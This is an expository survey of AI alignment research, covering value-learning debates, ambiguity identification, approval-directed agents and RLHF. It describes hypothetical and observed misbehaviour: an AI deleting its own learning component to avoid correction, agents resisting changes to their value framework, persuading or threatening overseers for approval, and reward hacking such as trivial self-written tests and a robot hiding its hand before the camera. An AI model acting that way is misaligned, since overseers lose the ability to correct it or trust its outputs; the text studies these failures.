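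Loosemore objected to definitions of this sort in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of his paper, where he called his opponents' definition of "intelligence" strange. He had a point about ordinary usage, since most people would question the sanity of anyone who proposed the jars. But the word matters less than he supposed, because a machine that plans brilliantly towards a terrible goal is just as dangerous if everyone calls it insane. The orthogonality thesis is also limited, because it covers only which combinations are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

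The obvious remedy is to make the programmers' intention the AI's goal. Bensinger accepted that this would work if anyone could write such a goal, but said that writing it would mean solving the original problem. His main objection was that programmers have to write the goal of a *seed AI*, an early system that later improves itself, before it understands much about people. They cannot use the finished superintelligence's understanding to write the program it will grow from. If they tell the seed to become friendly once it is clever enough to know what that means, they still have to describe what it should look for, and an error in that description will persist.

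Bensinger also doubted that understanding human sentences was easier than understanding human values. The meaning of "be friendly" depends on most of what people care about, so a machine might have to learn those values before it could understand the sentence. He thought competence would be easier to improve than kindness, because a program that writes faulty code soon gets an error message, while nothing comparable happens to one that gives a wrong answer to an ethical dilemma. He therefore expected that people might work out how to build a decent artificial programmer before they knew how to build an excellent artificial moralist. Much of his case for urgency depends on this forecast.

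### Two concepts of a chocolate bar

In *Learning values versus learning knowledge*, Armstrong used the concept of a chocolate bar to discuss the same gap. He argued that nobody can define "chocolate bar" exactly, but an AI living among people would probably learn the concept well enough. As long as the concept is only a piece of knowledge, the AI benefits from getting it right.

If the programmers instead tell the AI to create chocolate bars, give it an incomplete definition and leave it to learn the rest, the AI benefits from a definition that makes the bars easy to produce. Armstrong expected it to count any collection of more than one atom as a "chocolate bar" when pursuing its goal, and to keep a separate concept, which he called "Schocolate bar", for the things people eat. He compared this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

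Loosemore replied under the post that Armstrong had designed the example to go wrong. He said that all definitions are incomplete and that people manage well without exploiting the gaps, except for teenagers, who will claim to have taken out the rubbish because the wastebasket in their own room is empty. Another commenter asked why an AI that can rewrite its goal to make it easier would act on the physical world at all, when it could just declare itself satisfied. The commenter argued that any useful AI must already have some protection against that.

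Armstrong's example is less general than he claimed. Dewey's value learner, for instance, gains nothing from choosing a convenient definition if its goal is to find the right one and its designers have given it a sound rule for weighing evidence. The example applies when the goal is to produce whatever fits the incomplete definition most easily. Armstrong thought programmers would write such a goal without realising it, and this was reasonable because the specific proposals he knew of had flaws of this kind.

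One reader suggested asking the AI for things that as many people as possible would understand to be chocolate bars. Armstrong answered that this only replaces one English phrase with another, and that "understand" is no easier to define than "chocolate". He argued that at some point something has to make the AI use its knowledge honestly in pursuing the goal. He conceded that this step might be trivial, but nobody had yet shown how to do it.

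### Raising a machine among people

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher sympathetic to Loosemore, tried to state a version of the idea that was easier to defend. In a 2015 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he admitted that he did not fully follow Loosemore's reasoning, and proposed what he called the *value learning thesis*. It concerns a system whose intelligence grows to human level. People teach it human values consistently and thoroughly through its real interactions with them, and it has little computing power beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask. Goertzel thought such a system would very probably act on human values once it reached human level.

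Goertzel's reason was that having values takes less effort than faking them. Liars have to keep track of their lies, and people who live for years in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting its customs. He argued that because human values are complicated, a system with limited resources would find it simpler to acquire them than to keep pretending. Yudkowsky had used the same complexity to argue that a machine would be unlikely to get human values right by chance. The two claims are compatible because Goertzel was describing a machine that people had carefully taught.

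Sotala gave him an awkward example. An acquaintance with strong psychopathic traits had believed until quite late in life that people cried when hurt only to win sympathy. The acquaintance got on well socially, and was even charismatic, and discovered the truth only when a partner was crying in their arms. The pretence had taken little effort because the person had a simple, mistaken theory of other people that produced acceptable behaviour, and did not have to maintain a false story alongside a true one. A machine that learned "do what gets approval" would be in a similar position, and might need less computing power than one that had learned to care.

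Sotala gave two further reasons why a machine might learn human values in tests and extend them differently later. Many people may behave decently partly because others hold them to account, so a machine could learn that decency is rewarded and stop behaving decently when it no longer was. Values also depend on needs. Someone who enjoys meat has a reason to resist the idea that a cow's life matters as much as a person's. A machine that does not eat lacks that reason and might adopt the idea much faster than people would. It is less clear that this would be a failure, since the idea could be correct.

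Goertzel's companion *value evolution thesis* states that a machine with human values, if it improved itself cautiously, would end up with much the same range of future values as people who cautiously enhanced their own brains. The machine would need to share the view that a mind matters for its patterns and not for the material it runs on. He expected these future values to differ radically from present human values, as modern values differ from those of cavemen. This did not worry him, though it would worry many of the people whose values the machine had learned. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, a later journal version, he described both theses as far from definitively proven, though more solid than Bostrom's.

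### Where the machine keeps its goals

Much of the argument made no progress because the two sides were picturing different machines. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), one of Loosemore's main targets, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm explain in a note that they mean a machine with a utility function that assigns values to states of the world. Such a machine can gain knowledge while the function stays as its programmers wrote it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion compared this to building faulty arithmetic into an AI that learns everything else. The AI would never discover its errors, because it would check its sums with the same faulty arithmetic.

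Loosemore and his supporters pictured a machine whose goals and knowledge are made of the same learned material, so that understanding happiness better directly changes what the machine tries to bring about. One of them said that walling off the goals was like designing a car whose wheels fall off at the press of a button, which is possible but takes more work and produces something nobody would want. Bensinger's reply is correct for a machine with a fixed function, and Loosemore's contradiction disappears in that case. But if the machine's goals are learned, the reply assumes a separation between goals and knowledge that the designers may never have made.

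Loosemore partly conceded this in the discussion of his paper. He agreed that certain planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour in the stories, but thought that a machine built on them would act too erratically throughout its development to ever become dangerous. That is a prediction about engineering, and a much weaker claim than the logical incoherence he had asserted in his abstract. To support it, he needed to show that machines with separate goals cannot become very capable, and that the constraints that make a swarm system competent would also make it benevolent. Nobody could check this against his own design, most of which he said he had kept private because the mechanisms that made it safer would also make it powerful.

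A machine that learns its goals still needs a link between knowledge and motivation. In learning about people, it will learn what cruel people want as well as what kind people want, and something has to determine which it adopts. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, later described the underlying puzzle. To judge one supposedly final value against another, a system seems to need a further standard, and that standard then looks like its real final value.

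Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Armstrong had shown that a machine could understand people perfectly and still pursue something else, which refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good behaviour. To show that this was likely, they still needed evidence that builders would keep goals separate from knowledge, or that goals learned from people would go wrong in a similar way. Sotala thought nearly everyone would agree that a machine can do harm by being indifferent to things people value, and that the real disagreement was over how hard it is to make a machine care about them. He had once believed that even humanity's best minds would probably fail at this. By 2015 he thought they would probably succeed if they took the problem seriously, partly because learning systems given simple language tasks had picked up a good deal about the world as a side effect.

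Armstrong told his critics that he would build practical examples of the failures he had in mind, to give them something definite to argue about. He soon presented a first formal model, in which giving the AI more information made it less accurate.

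## Learning from labelled outcomes and asking about unclear cases

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considered what programmers would have to build for a machine to learn values from labelled examples, much as a cat recogniser learns from labelled photographs. He thought this was more promising than writing values out by hand, but much of his paper describes parts of such a system that nobody knew how to make.

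Soares's machine classifies outcomes, much as a cat recogniser classifies pictures. It uses a causal model of the world to predict the outcome of each action it could take, then takes the action whose predicted outcome it rates highest. People teach it by labelling outcomes as good or bad, and each label changes how the machine rates similar outcomes. For example, if they label a ward full of patients in pain as bad, the machine should lower its rating of any plan that would leave people in pain.

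### What happens to whatever the labels leave out

Soares used Hibbard's happiness recogniser to show the effect of an incomplete goal. He imagined describing every possible outcome by the number of happy-looking, human-shaped objects in it, their average size and their average moral importance. In nearly all human experience, these objects have been people, so they have been roughly two metres tall and have mattered as much as people do. A goal that only counts the objects leaves out their size and moral importance.

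With 60 tonnes of material, the machine could make 1,000 people weighing 60 kilograms each or a million smiling mechanical dolls weighing 60 grams each. The dolls have no moral worth, but there would be a thousand times as many smiles. The machine would choose them only because large or morally valuable objects use more material per smile.

Soares compared this to a theorem in linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum within limits. If a best solution exists, at least one lies at a corner of the region the limits allow. Real outcomes don't form such a tidy region, so the comparison is only an analogy. He also quoted Stuart Russell, who wrote that a system will "often" push variables missing from its objective to extreme values.

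Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, later proved a version of the claim. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the machine's goal includes only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal.

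One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose each starts at 5 and none can fall below 0. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement will raise each to about 7.1 and reduce the other two to 0. The sum of revenue and engagement rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

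The proof depends on competition for resources, and a machine has no reason to change something it can leave alone without giving up resources. This limits the argument when it is applied to a recommendation system, but much less when it is applied to a superintelligence that could use almost any matter or energy.

### Why patching the goal does not help

Programmers might respond by forbidding each bad plan as they think of it. To stop the machine from building dolls, they could require the smiles to come from real people, but it might then drug everyone. If they banned drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Each ban rules out one way to get a high count, but the machine is still maximising the count, so it uses the next best way. Soares thought it unwise to build a machine that searches for such plans, even if its programmers expected the search to fail.

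People are also bad at predicting what a search will find. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to develop a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. Soares explains that in a simulation limited to the features people considered relevant, the algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator. On real hardware, it turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

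In the LessWrong discussion of *The Value Learning Problem*, one reader preferred to start from a simple approximation, such as life expectancy adjusted for health, because people would generally choose to be born in societies where it is high. Another reader cited Goodhart's law and replied that life expectancy goes along with other good things today, but a machine that maximised it could find many ways to make lives longer and worse. Adjusting for quality would solve this only if "quality" included everything that makes a life good, and that measure would be as hard to write as the original goal.

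### Removing the part that learns

Labels can correct a bad rating only while the machine continues to learn from them. Suppose it currently rates a future full of smiling dolls at 100 and one with fewer dolls and more happy people at 20. It predicts that its programmers will soon label the dolls as bad, and that it would then bring about the second future. If it can delete the part of its program that learns from labels, it will, because it then expects a future it currently rates at 100 instead of 20.

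Programmers could try to lock this part of the code, but Soares doubted that a lock would hold once the machine could understand and modify itself. He wanted the machine to give the deletion itself a low rating, but he knew of no complete proposal for doing this.

Dewey's value learner avoids the simple form of the mistake, because it judges each possible future by the values it would have reason to think correct in that future. But MIRI's technical research agenda warned that an agent uncertain about values would still have an incentive to resist changes to the framework it uses to learn them. If its designers had given it a faulty rule for interpreting evidence, it would try to keep that rule. The agenda also rejected simple penalties for deception, because an agent could resist correction in ways that fell just outside the definition of "deception".

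### Diamonds without atoms

A machine's model of the world may change after people have labelled its training outcomes. Soares gives the example of a machine with the simple goal of producing diamond. Its programmers think in terms of atoms, so they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the machine's model.

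The machine then learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but has no separate entry for atoms. The tool therefore finds no carbon, so no outcome in the new model appears to contain diamond.

Suppose the machine is 99.9 per cent sure of the new physics and gives a 0.1 per cent chance to the old physics, in which atoms are fundamental. One plan would produce a tonne of diamond if the new physics is right and 9 kilograms if the old physics is. Another would produce nothing under the new physics and 10 kilograms under the old. The machine counts the tonne as zero, so the first plan is worth 0.001 × 9 = 0.009 and the second 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. It therefore chooses the second plan, even though it is almost certain that this plan will produce no diamond.

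A sensible machine would work out that a nucleus with six protons is what its programmers meant by carbon. Researchers call this task *ontology identification*, where an ontology is the list of things that a model treats as existing. Soares suggested that the machine could keep the original observations and, each time its model improved, work out again what people had labelled. He considered the idea promising but far from usable.

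The example is harsh because the programmers attached their labels to one component of the machine's model. People learned about nuclei without losing interest in diamonds, partly because they also knew diamonds by their hardness, sparkle and price. A machine that could recognize diamonds in several ways should also cope better when its model of physics changes. Soares came close to this point when he said that goals probably belong at higher levels of description than atoms. The problem is still serious for values, since a description of the world in terms of particles does not include "person" or "suffering".

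### Happy people and machines that mimic them

Even if the machine keeps learning and its concepts still refer to the right things, it may learn the wrong rule from the labels. Suppose the training set contains many happy people, all rated highly, and many cases of pointless suffering, all rated poorly. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are valuable. A machine that learned this rule would also value mechanical dolls that proclaim happiness, much as the network in the tank story learned to detect cloudy weather instead of tanks.

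One low-rated example of a smiling doll would rule this out, but Soares thought someone could easily forget to include one because the point is too obvious to mention. He worried about how many other obvious points people would miss. Testing would not reliably reveal them, because people who overlook something when choosing the training examples will probably overlook it again when designing the tests.

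Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a real case of a misleading training set, a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin tube in place to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to detect the tube and then do worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### Asking about wind before brains

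Soares's remedy was *ambiguity identification*. The machine would look for a feature whose importance it couldn't determine from its training examples, and then ask people about a new case that resembles those examples except in that feature. For example, it could describe a happy dinner party and ask whether the evening would be just as good if the guests had no brains.

Any set of examples fails to settle which of an enormous number of features matter. Soares imagined a machine that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. The programmers lose interest long before it asks whether brains are necessary.

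If 1,000 features never varied in the training data and the programmers answer 20 questions a day, a machine that asks in random order will take about 25 days on average to reach the question about brains. Asking about combinations of features would take far longer.

One of Soares's suggestions was to study how people learn concepts from very few examples. In the LessWrong discussion, Sotala pointed out that psychologists were already working on almost exactly this problem, and Soares added references to their research. A child who sees three horses and hears the word "horse" each time does not conclude that it means "animal". If it did, seeing only horses would be a strange coincidence, since even if one animal in ten were a horse, three animals picked at random would all be horses only once in 1,000 times.

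This reasoning helps the learner infer that brains matter, because it would be odd for every valuable outcome to contain them if they did not. But every valuable outcome so far has also taken place near the Earth, so the same reasoning would make being near the Earth look essential. To tell the two cases apart, the learner needs some prior idea of what people care about.

### Using a model of people to choose the questions

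A machine that understood people well would already know that they care more about brains than about breezes. Soares therefore considered a "do what I mean" design. Programmers would mark part of the machine's world model as the model of its operator, write rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that part, and use those preferences to adjust the ratings of outcomes. The machine could then fill many of the gaps in its labels itself and ask about the rest in a sensible order.

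He regarded inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from behaviour, as an early step in this direction. But existing versions described preferences in terms of what people observe. Suppose an operator asks the machine to hide a friend who is in danger. The machine could take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on the operator's comfort, and report that the friend is safe. If the operator believes the report, abandoning the friend produces more pleasant observations for the operator.

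With this design, the machine could also raise its ratings by making the operator easier to please, a fault Hibbard found in his own plan in 2012. Programmers cannot simply forbid it to influence the operator, because every question it asks has some influence. Soares thought this kind of design would be critical in the long run but hard to make immediate progress on.

Christiano was less worried about whether the machine could find the right questions. In a comment on *inductive ambiguity*, an entry in Arbital's online guide to AI alignment, he argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two competing ways to classify a new case. The remaining problem, in his view, was whether the machine would be motivated to ask. A reply on Arbital objected that a machine that must learn by induction what a "user" is and what users want cannot rely on that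 knowledge while still acquiring it. Another comment suggested that earlier and easier inferences could guide later ones, but only if designers thought hard about how much to trust the earliest ones.

### The problem restated for machine learning

In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, put ambiguity identification first among eight research problems. They wanted a system that could tell when its training data left the right answer highly uncertain, and that consulted people only when necessary. They also wanted unusually strong guarantees, such as no significant mistakes at all after a certain period. They considered several existing methods:

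| Method | What it does with an unclear case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian classifier | Keeps probabilities for its own settings, so it is unsure when the answer depends on a setting the data left open | Must already have a setting for the relevant feature, such as brightness |
| Active learning | Keeps several rules that fit the labels and asks about examples on which they disagree | Usually assumes very simple rules, or new cases from a known source |
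| Conformal prediction | Gives a set of answers that includes the right one about, say, 95 per cent of the time | A single error could be disastrous |
| KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning | Answers only when all its remaining rules agree, and otherwise asks | Efficient only for simple sets of rules, one of which must be right |

KWIK learning comes closest to what Soares wanted. Suppose a system has 1,000 candidate rules and one of them is always right. Whenever the remaining rules disagree about a case, a person supplies the answer, which eliminates at least one wrong rule. The system therefore asks at most 999 questions and never makes a mistake. But a rule with only 50 on-off settings has about a million billion versions, so the limit on questions would be too high to be useful.

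The guarantee also fails if the right rule is not among the candidates, which was the weakness of Dewey's pool of utility functions. The method doesn't put the questions in a sensible order either. For example, the system will ask about wind if some of the candidate rules involve it.

Active learning has a subtler problem, which Arbital illustrates with the tank detector. Brightness is a simple rule, so the system would probably learn it first. It might then show its user random patterns of medium brightness to find exactly where the boundary lies. The user, unaware of what the system is testing, would answer that none of them are tanks, and the system would only make its brightness rule more precise. It needs to detect that its labels could have been about something other than brightness.

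Taylor and colleagues also wanted systems to have *conservative concepts*, which exclude strange cases, so that they would not technically satisfy their goals by producing something odd and undesirable. If people show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and ask it to make more, it should make fairly ordinary ones, not minuscule ones that are cheaper to make. One way to do this is to let the system act only on unambiguously positive cases. A machine that followed this policy would not build smiling dolls, even if nobody had thought to label one. However, a concept that is too narrow would allow only exact copies of the 10,000 examples.

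MIRI did not pursue this agenda for long. It explained in its *2017 in review* (2018) that it had reduced its focus on this work because the problems had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The researchers involved moved to other projects.

### Systems that notice what their teachers left unclear

Others have since implemented parts of the remedy. Lee and colleagues trained a network to find several rules that fit the same labels but give different answers on new, unlabelled images. For instance, if every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, one rule may detect the animal and another the background. The system then asks about an image on which the rules disagree, such as a cow in a desert.

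In tests where an irrelevant feature predicted every training label, this method did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128. This shows that a learner can discover an alternative rule without anyone describing it in advance. But the method needs unlabelled examples of the new setting, and nobody has examples of the futures a superintelligence might create.

Robots can look for gaps in how people teach them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that people are consistent about the features they teach well. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at many different distances. The variation could mean that the distance doesn't matter, or that the person was too busy with the cup to pay attention to the distance. The robot explains in words what it is unsure about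 and asks for new demonstrations.

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot instead asks people to compare options that differ in the unclear features. In simulation, when the robot could ask only a few questions, this method beat a standard way of choosing them by up to 30.8 per cent. This is a practical answer to the worry about wind, at least for features the robot already represents.

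Language models provide some evidence for Christiano's view that motivation matters more than ability. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear ones ambiguous. When given only the question, they nearly always answered it, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5 per cent of the time. Su and Cardie suggest that training had rewarded answering more than asking for clarification.

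Developers can train models to ask when a task is ambiguous, as Anthropic describes doing with its Claude models in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company's coding agent stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and found that the main problem was unnecessary questions. In one type of task, a group is choosing an apartment and the model doesn't know one of the group's preferences. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the model should choose it without asking. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in about 93 per cent of 4,320 tasks, but 303 of its 321 errors came when it already had enough information to act. The same was true of 468 of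 Claude 5 Sonnet's 551 errors.

Part of this was due to the instructions. Li and colleagues also used pairs of similar tasks, only one of which called for a question or a proposed change to the request. When the instructions spelled out what each kind of response had to contain, the share of pairs that GPT-6 Astra got entirely right rose from 77 to 98 per cent. The models had an advantage over Soares's machine because each task specified the possible preferences or objectives. They never had to identify one that everybody had forgotten to mention.

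## From approval-directed agents to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Soares's machine would rate outcomes, so its teachers would have to foresee which features of an outcome might matter. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano (2014) proposed that people instead judge each action a machine takes, which is a much smaller task. He argued that only an extremely intelligent overseer could judge outcomes directly, because the outcome of a powerful agent's choices may include the entire future of the universe.

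### The action an overseer would rate highest

Christiano called the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the easiest case, Arthur already understands ordinary language and can work from a question about how Hugh would rate the action, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think.

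Because Arthur predicts the ratings, Hugh doesn't have to give them. If Arthur orders supplies for a hospital, it can place thousands of orders while Hugh is asleep, based on how it predicts he would rate them. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had more time, computers and assistants than he really has.

Christiano accepted a drawback of this design. Arthur does only what looks good to both itself and Hugh, so when it plays chess, it makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano suggested that Hugh could instead rate small steps in Arthur's thinking, such as which line of play to examine next. He also suggested that one agent could help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

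Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how good or bad each outcome would be. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is best and 0 to the others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 for crossing a bridge that holds, 0 for crossing one that collapses, and 0.995 for the detour, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99. That is below the detour's 0.995, so Arthur takes the detour.

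Christiano expected mistakes in this design to be fairly mild. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would work carelessly, and Hugh would soon notice. Arthur would also have no fixed goal to defend, so it would cooperate with repairs as long as Hugh would approve of cooperating.

### Approval now and approval later

An agent that maximises the approval it receives over time can behave differently. Suppose an assistant can either write Hugh an honest report, which he would rate 0.8, or persuade him that he is too busy to read reports. He would rate the persuasion 0.3, but would then give every later report a 1 without opening it. Over today and the next ten days, honest reports earn 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, and persuasion earns 0.3 + 10 × 1 = 10.3. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which adds up its rewards, would persuade him. Arthur compares only 0.8 with 0.3, so it writes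 the report, and it makes the same choice tomorrow.

The commenter on *Superintelligence 21* who expected an AI to torture people until they shouted "Friendly!" was objecting to both value learning and Christiano's scheme. But threatening Hugh is itself an action, and Hugh would rate it close to 0 if he considered it calmly. The agent chooses actions by that rating, so what Hugh might say later under threat does not affect its choice. A sceptical commenter in the same thread granted that such an agent would have no long-term plans and suggested using one to answer questions.

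This reply is weaker if Arthur has to learn what Hugh approves of from ratings that Hugh types in afterwards. Christiano thought Arthur would still not try to manipulate the ratings, because it would only predict them and pick the option with the highest predicted rating. But he acknowledged that someone else might get access to the keyboard, and that Arthur might give that person access by acting on the ratings it expected them to enter. Christiano would not have used this version in a high-stakes situation.

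Even if Arthur looks only one step ahead, it might maximise approval by choosing an action that Hugh rates highly only because he does not understand it, as Christiano granted. He proposed making Arthur's reasoning approval-directed as well, so that Arthur would look for such actions only if Hugh approved of looking.

That remedy requires control over how the agent thinks. Christiano admitted that developers would lack this control if they searched for an agent by trying out whole agents and judging them only by their behaviour. Agents that won approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere, just as evolution has not made people reliably maximise their number of descendants. In 2014 he thought researchers were unlikely to build AI that way, but training a large neural network is uncomfortably similar.

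Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a similar idea at Google DeepMind and cited Christiano's essay as an earlier statement of it. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the two steps together, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that made the second step easy. The researchers trained other copies on one step at a time, adding to the immediate reward an overseer's estimate of how useful the step would be later. These copies did not learn to write trivial tests. They scored lower on the reward used in training, but their code did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

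Farquhar and colleagues also proved that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence its later rewards. It still has an incentive to make a rater think its present action will turn out well, so the method shares Arthur's remaining weakness. The method also rules out strategies that no overseer would recognise as good. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. Training on human approval of each move would probably never have produced it.

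### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

Arthur was a thought experiment, but three years later researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind built a system that learned from real human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the system, which was meant for tasks such as scrambling an egg, where people know success when they see it but would struggle to write a formula for it. Shane Legg, a co-author, had argued with Yudkowsky about happy faces nine years earlier.

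Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, and paying somebody to reward every moment of it would cost far too much. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict people's judgements and supply the rewards in their place. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to collect higher scores from the reward model.
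2. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie, or said they could not tell.
3. Supervised learning adjusted the reward model to fit the choices people had made so far.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a score. The researchers assumed that these scores predict a person's choice as follows:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

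R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips, and exp(R) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power R. If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so totals of 102 and 101 give the same probability. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising answer changes the model more. Because people sometimes press the wrong key, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71. The prediction can then never exceed 0.95, however large the difference in scores.

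| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning on most games, and as good as ordinary training or better on some |
| Backflips by a hopping robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A running robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
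| Staying level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Stayed level much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. The abstract of the conference version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives the share as about 0.1 per cent. Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant.

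In the driving game Enduro, people gave better guidance than the game's own score. An agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the score gives it little to learn from. Human raters preferred clips in which the agent made progress towards overtaking, and it learned from their choices. But in Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level.

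The researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. This resembles Soares's ambiguity identification, but the researchers called their version crude, and on some tasks it worked worse than picking clips at random. The agent differed from Dewey's value learner, which asks questions because the answers would help it choose actions. In this system, the training procedure chose the questions, and the agent only tried to maximize the average of the reward models' scores.

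The agent was not approval-directed in the sense of the 2014 essay either. It maximised total predicted reward over time, so, unlike Arthur, it had an incentive to arrange later approval. Raters for the Atari games were instructed to judge only what happened in the clip and not to worry about how the agent had got into that situation. This was safe in a video game because the agent could influence the raters only through the clips.

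### A hand in front of the camera

The clips could mislead the raters, though. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the raters judge depth.

Nothing in the case suggests that the robot knew people were judging it. Raters approved of clips that looked like grasping, the reward model learned to predict their approval, and training favoured whatever movements earned it. This is a small, real example of Yudkowsky's point that a machine may pursue a sign of what people want instead of the thing itself. The problem was easy to fix because the researchers could look at the scene from another angle. Later studies of language models measured what happens when raters have no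 comparable way to check what they are shown.

A reward model can also go wrong when the raters make no mistakes. In one test, the researchers replaced people with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, and collected all the comparisons at the beginning, before the agent could play well. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, playing endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. The researchers concluded that people need to keep judging the agent as it learns.

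### From clips to text

DeepMind (2017) named feedback in natural language as one possible next step. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues instead had people judge text written by a language model. The model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, had already learned to predict text from the web. For each passage, it wrote four continuations and a person chose the best. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, using the same formula extended from two options to four, and then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly.

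A language model that only chases a high score can end up writing nonsense that the reward model happens to like. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability the model in training gives that text, and ρ is the probability the original model gives it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

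Suppose β is 0.1, the value used for news summaries. A text that training has made 20 times more likely loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points. One that training has made a million times more likely loses about 1.4. If their original scores are 1.5 and 2, the penalty lowers them to about 1.2 and 0.6, so the more ordinary text scores higher. The penalty keeps the writing coherent and keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores can be trusted.

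For simple matters of style, this worked well with very little data. After 5,000 human choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations 86 per cent of the time to those of the original model. They also preferred its cheerful passages 77 per cent of the time to those of a model that had learned cheerfulness from a classifier of product reviews.

Training worked less well for summaries, even with 60,000 judgements. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71 per cent of the time for posts on the forum Reddit and 98 per cent of the time for news articles. Yet raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96 per cent of cases for Reddit and 84 per cent for news.

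Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations for the copying. The first was that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But this does not explain why raters preferred copied sentences to the human summaries. The researchers also suspected that some raters worked quickly by checking mainly for copying, which is much easier than judging a summary. The task was hard even for careful judges. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, any two of them agreed only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

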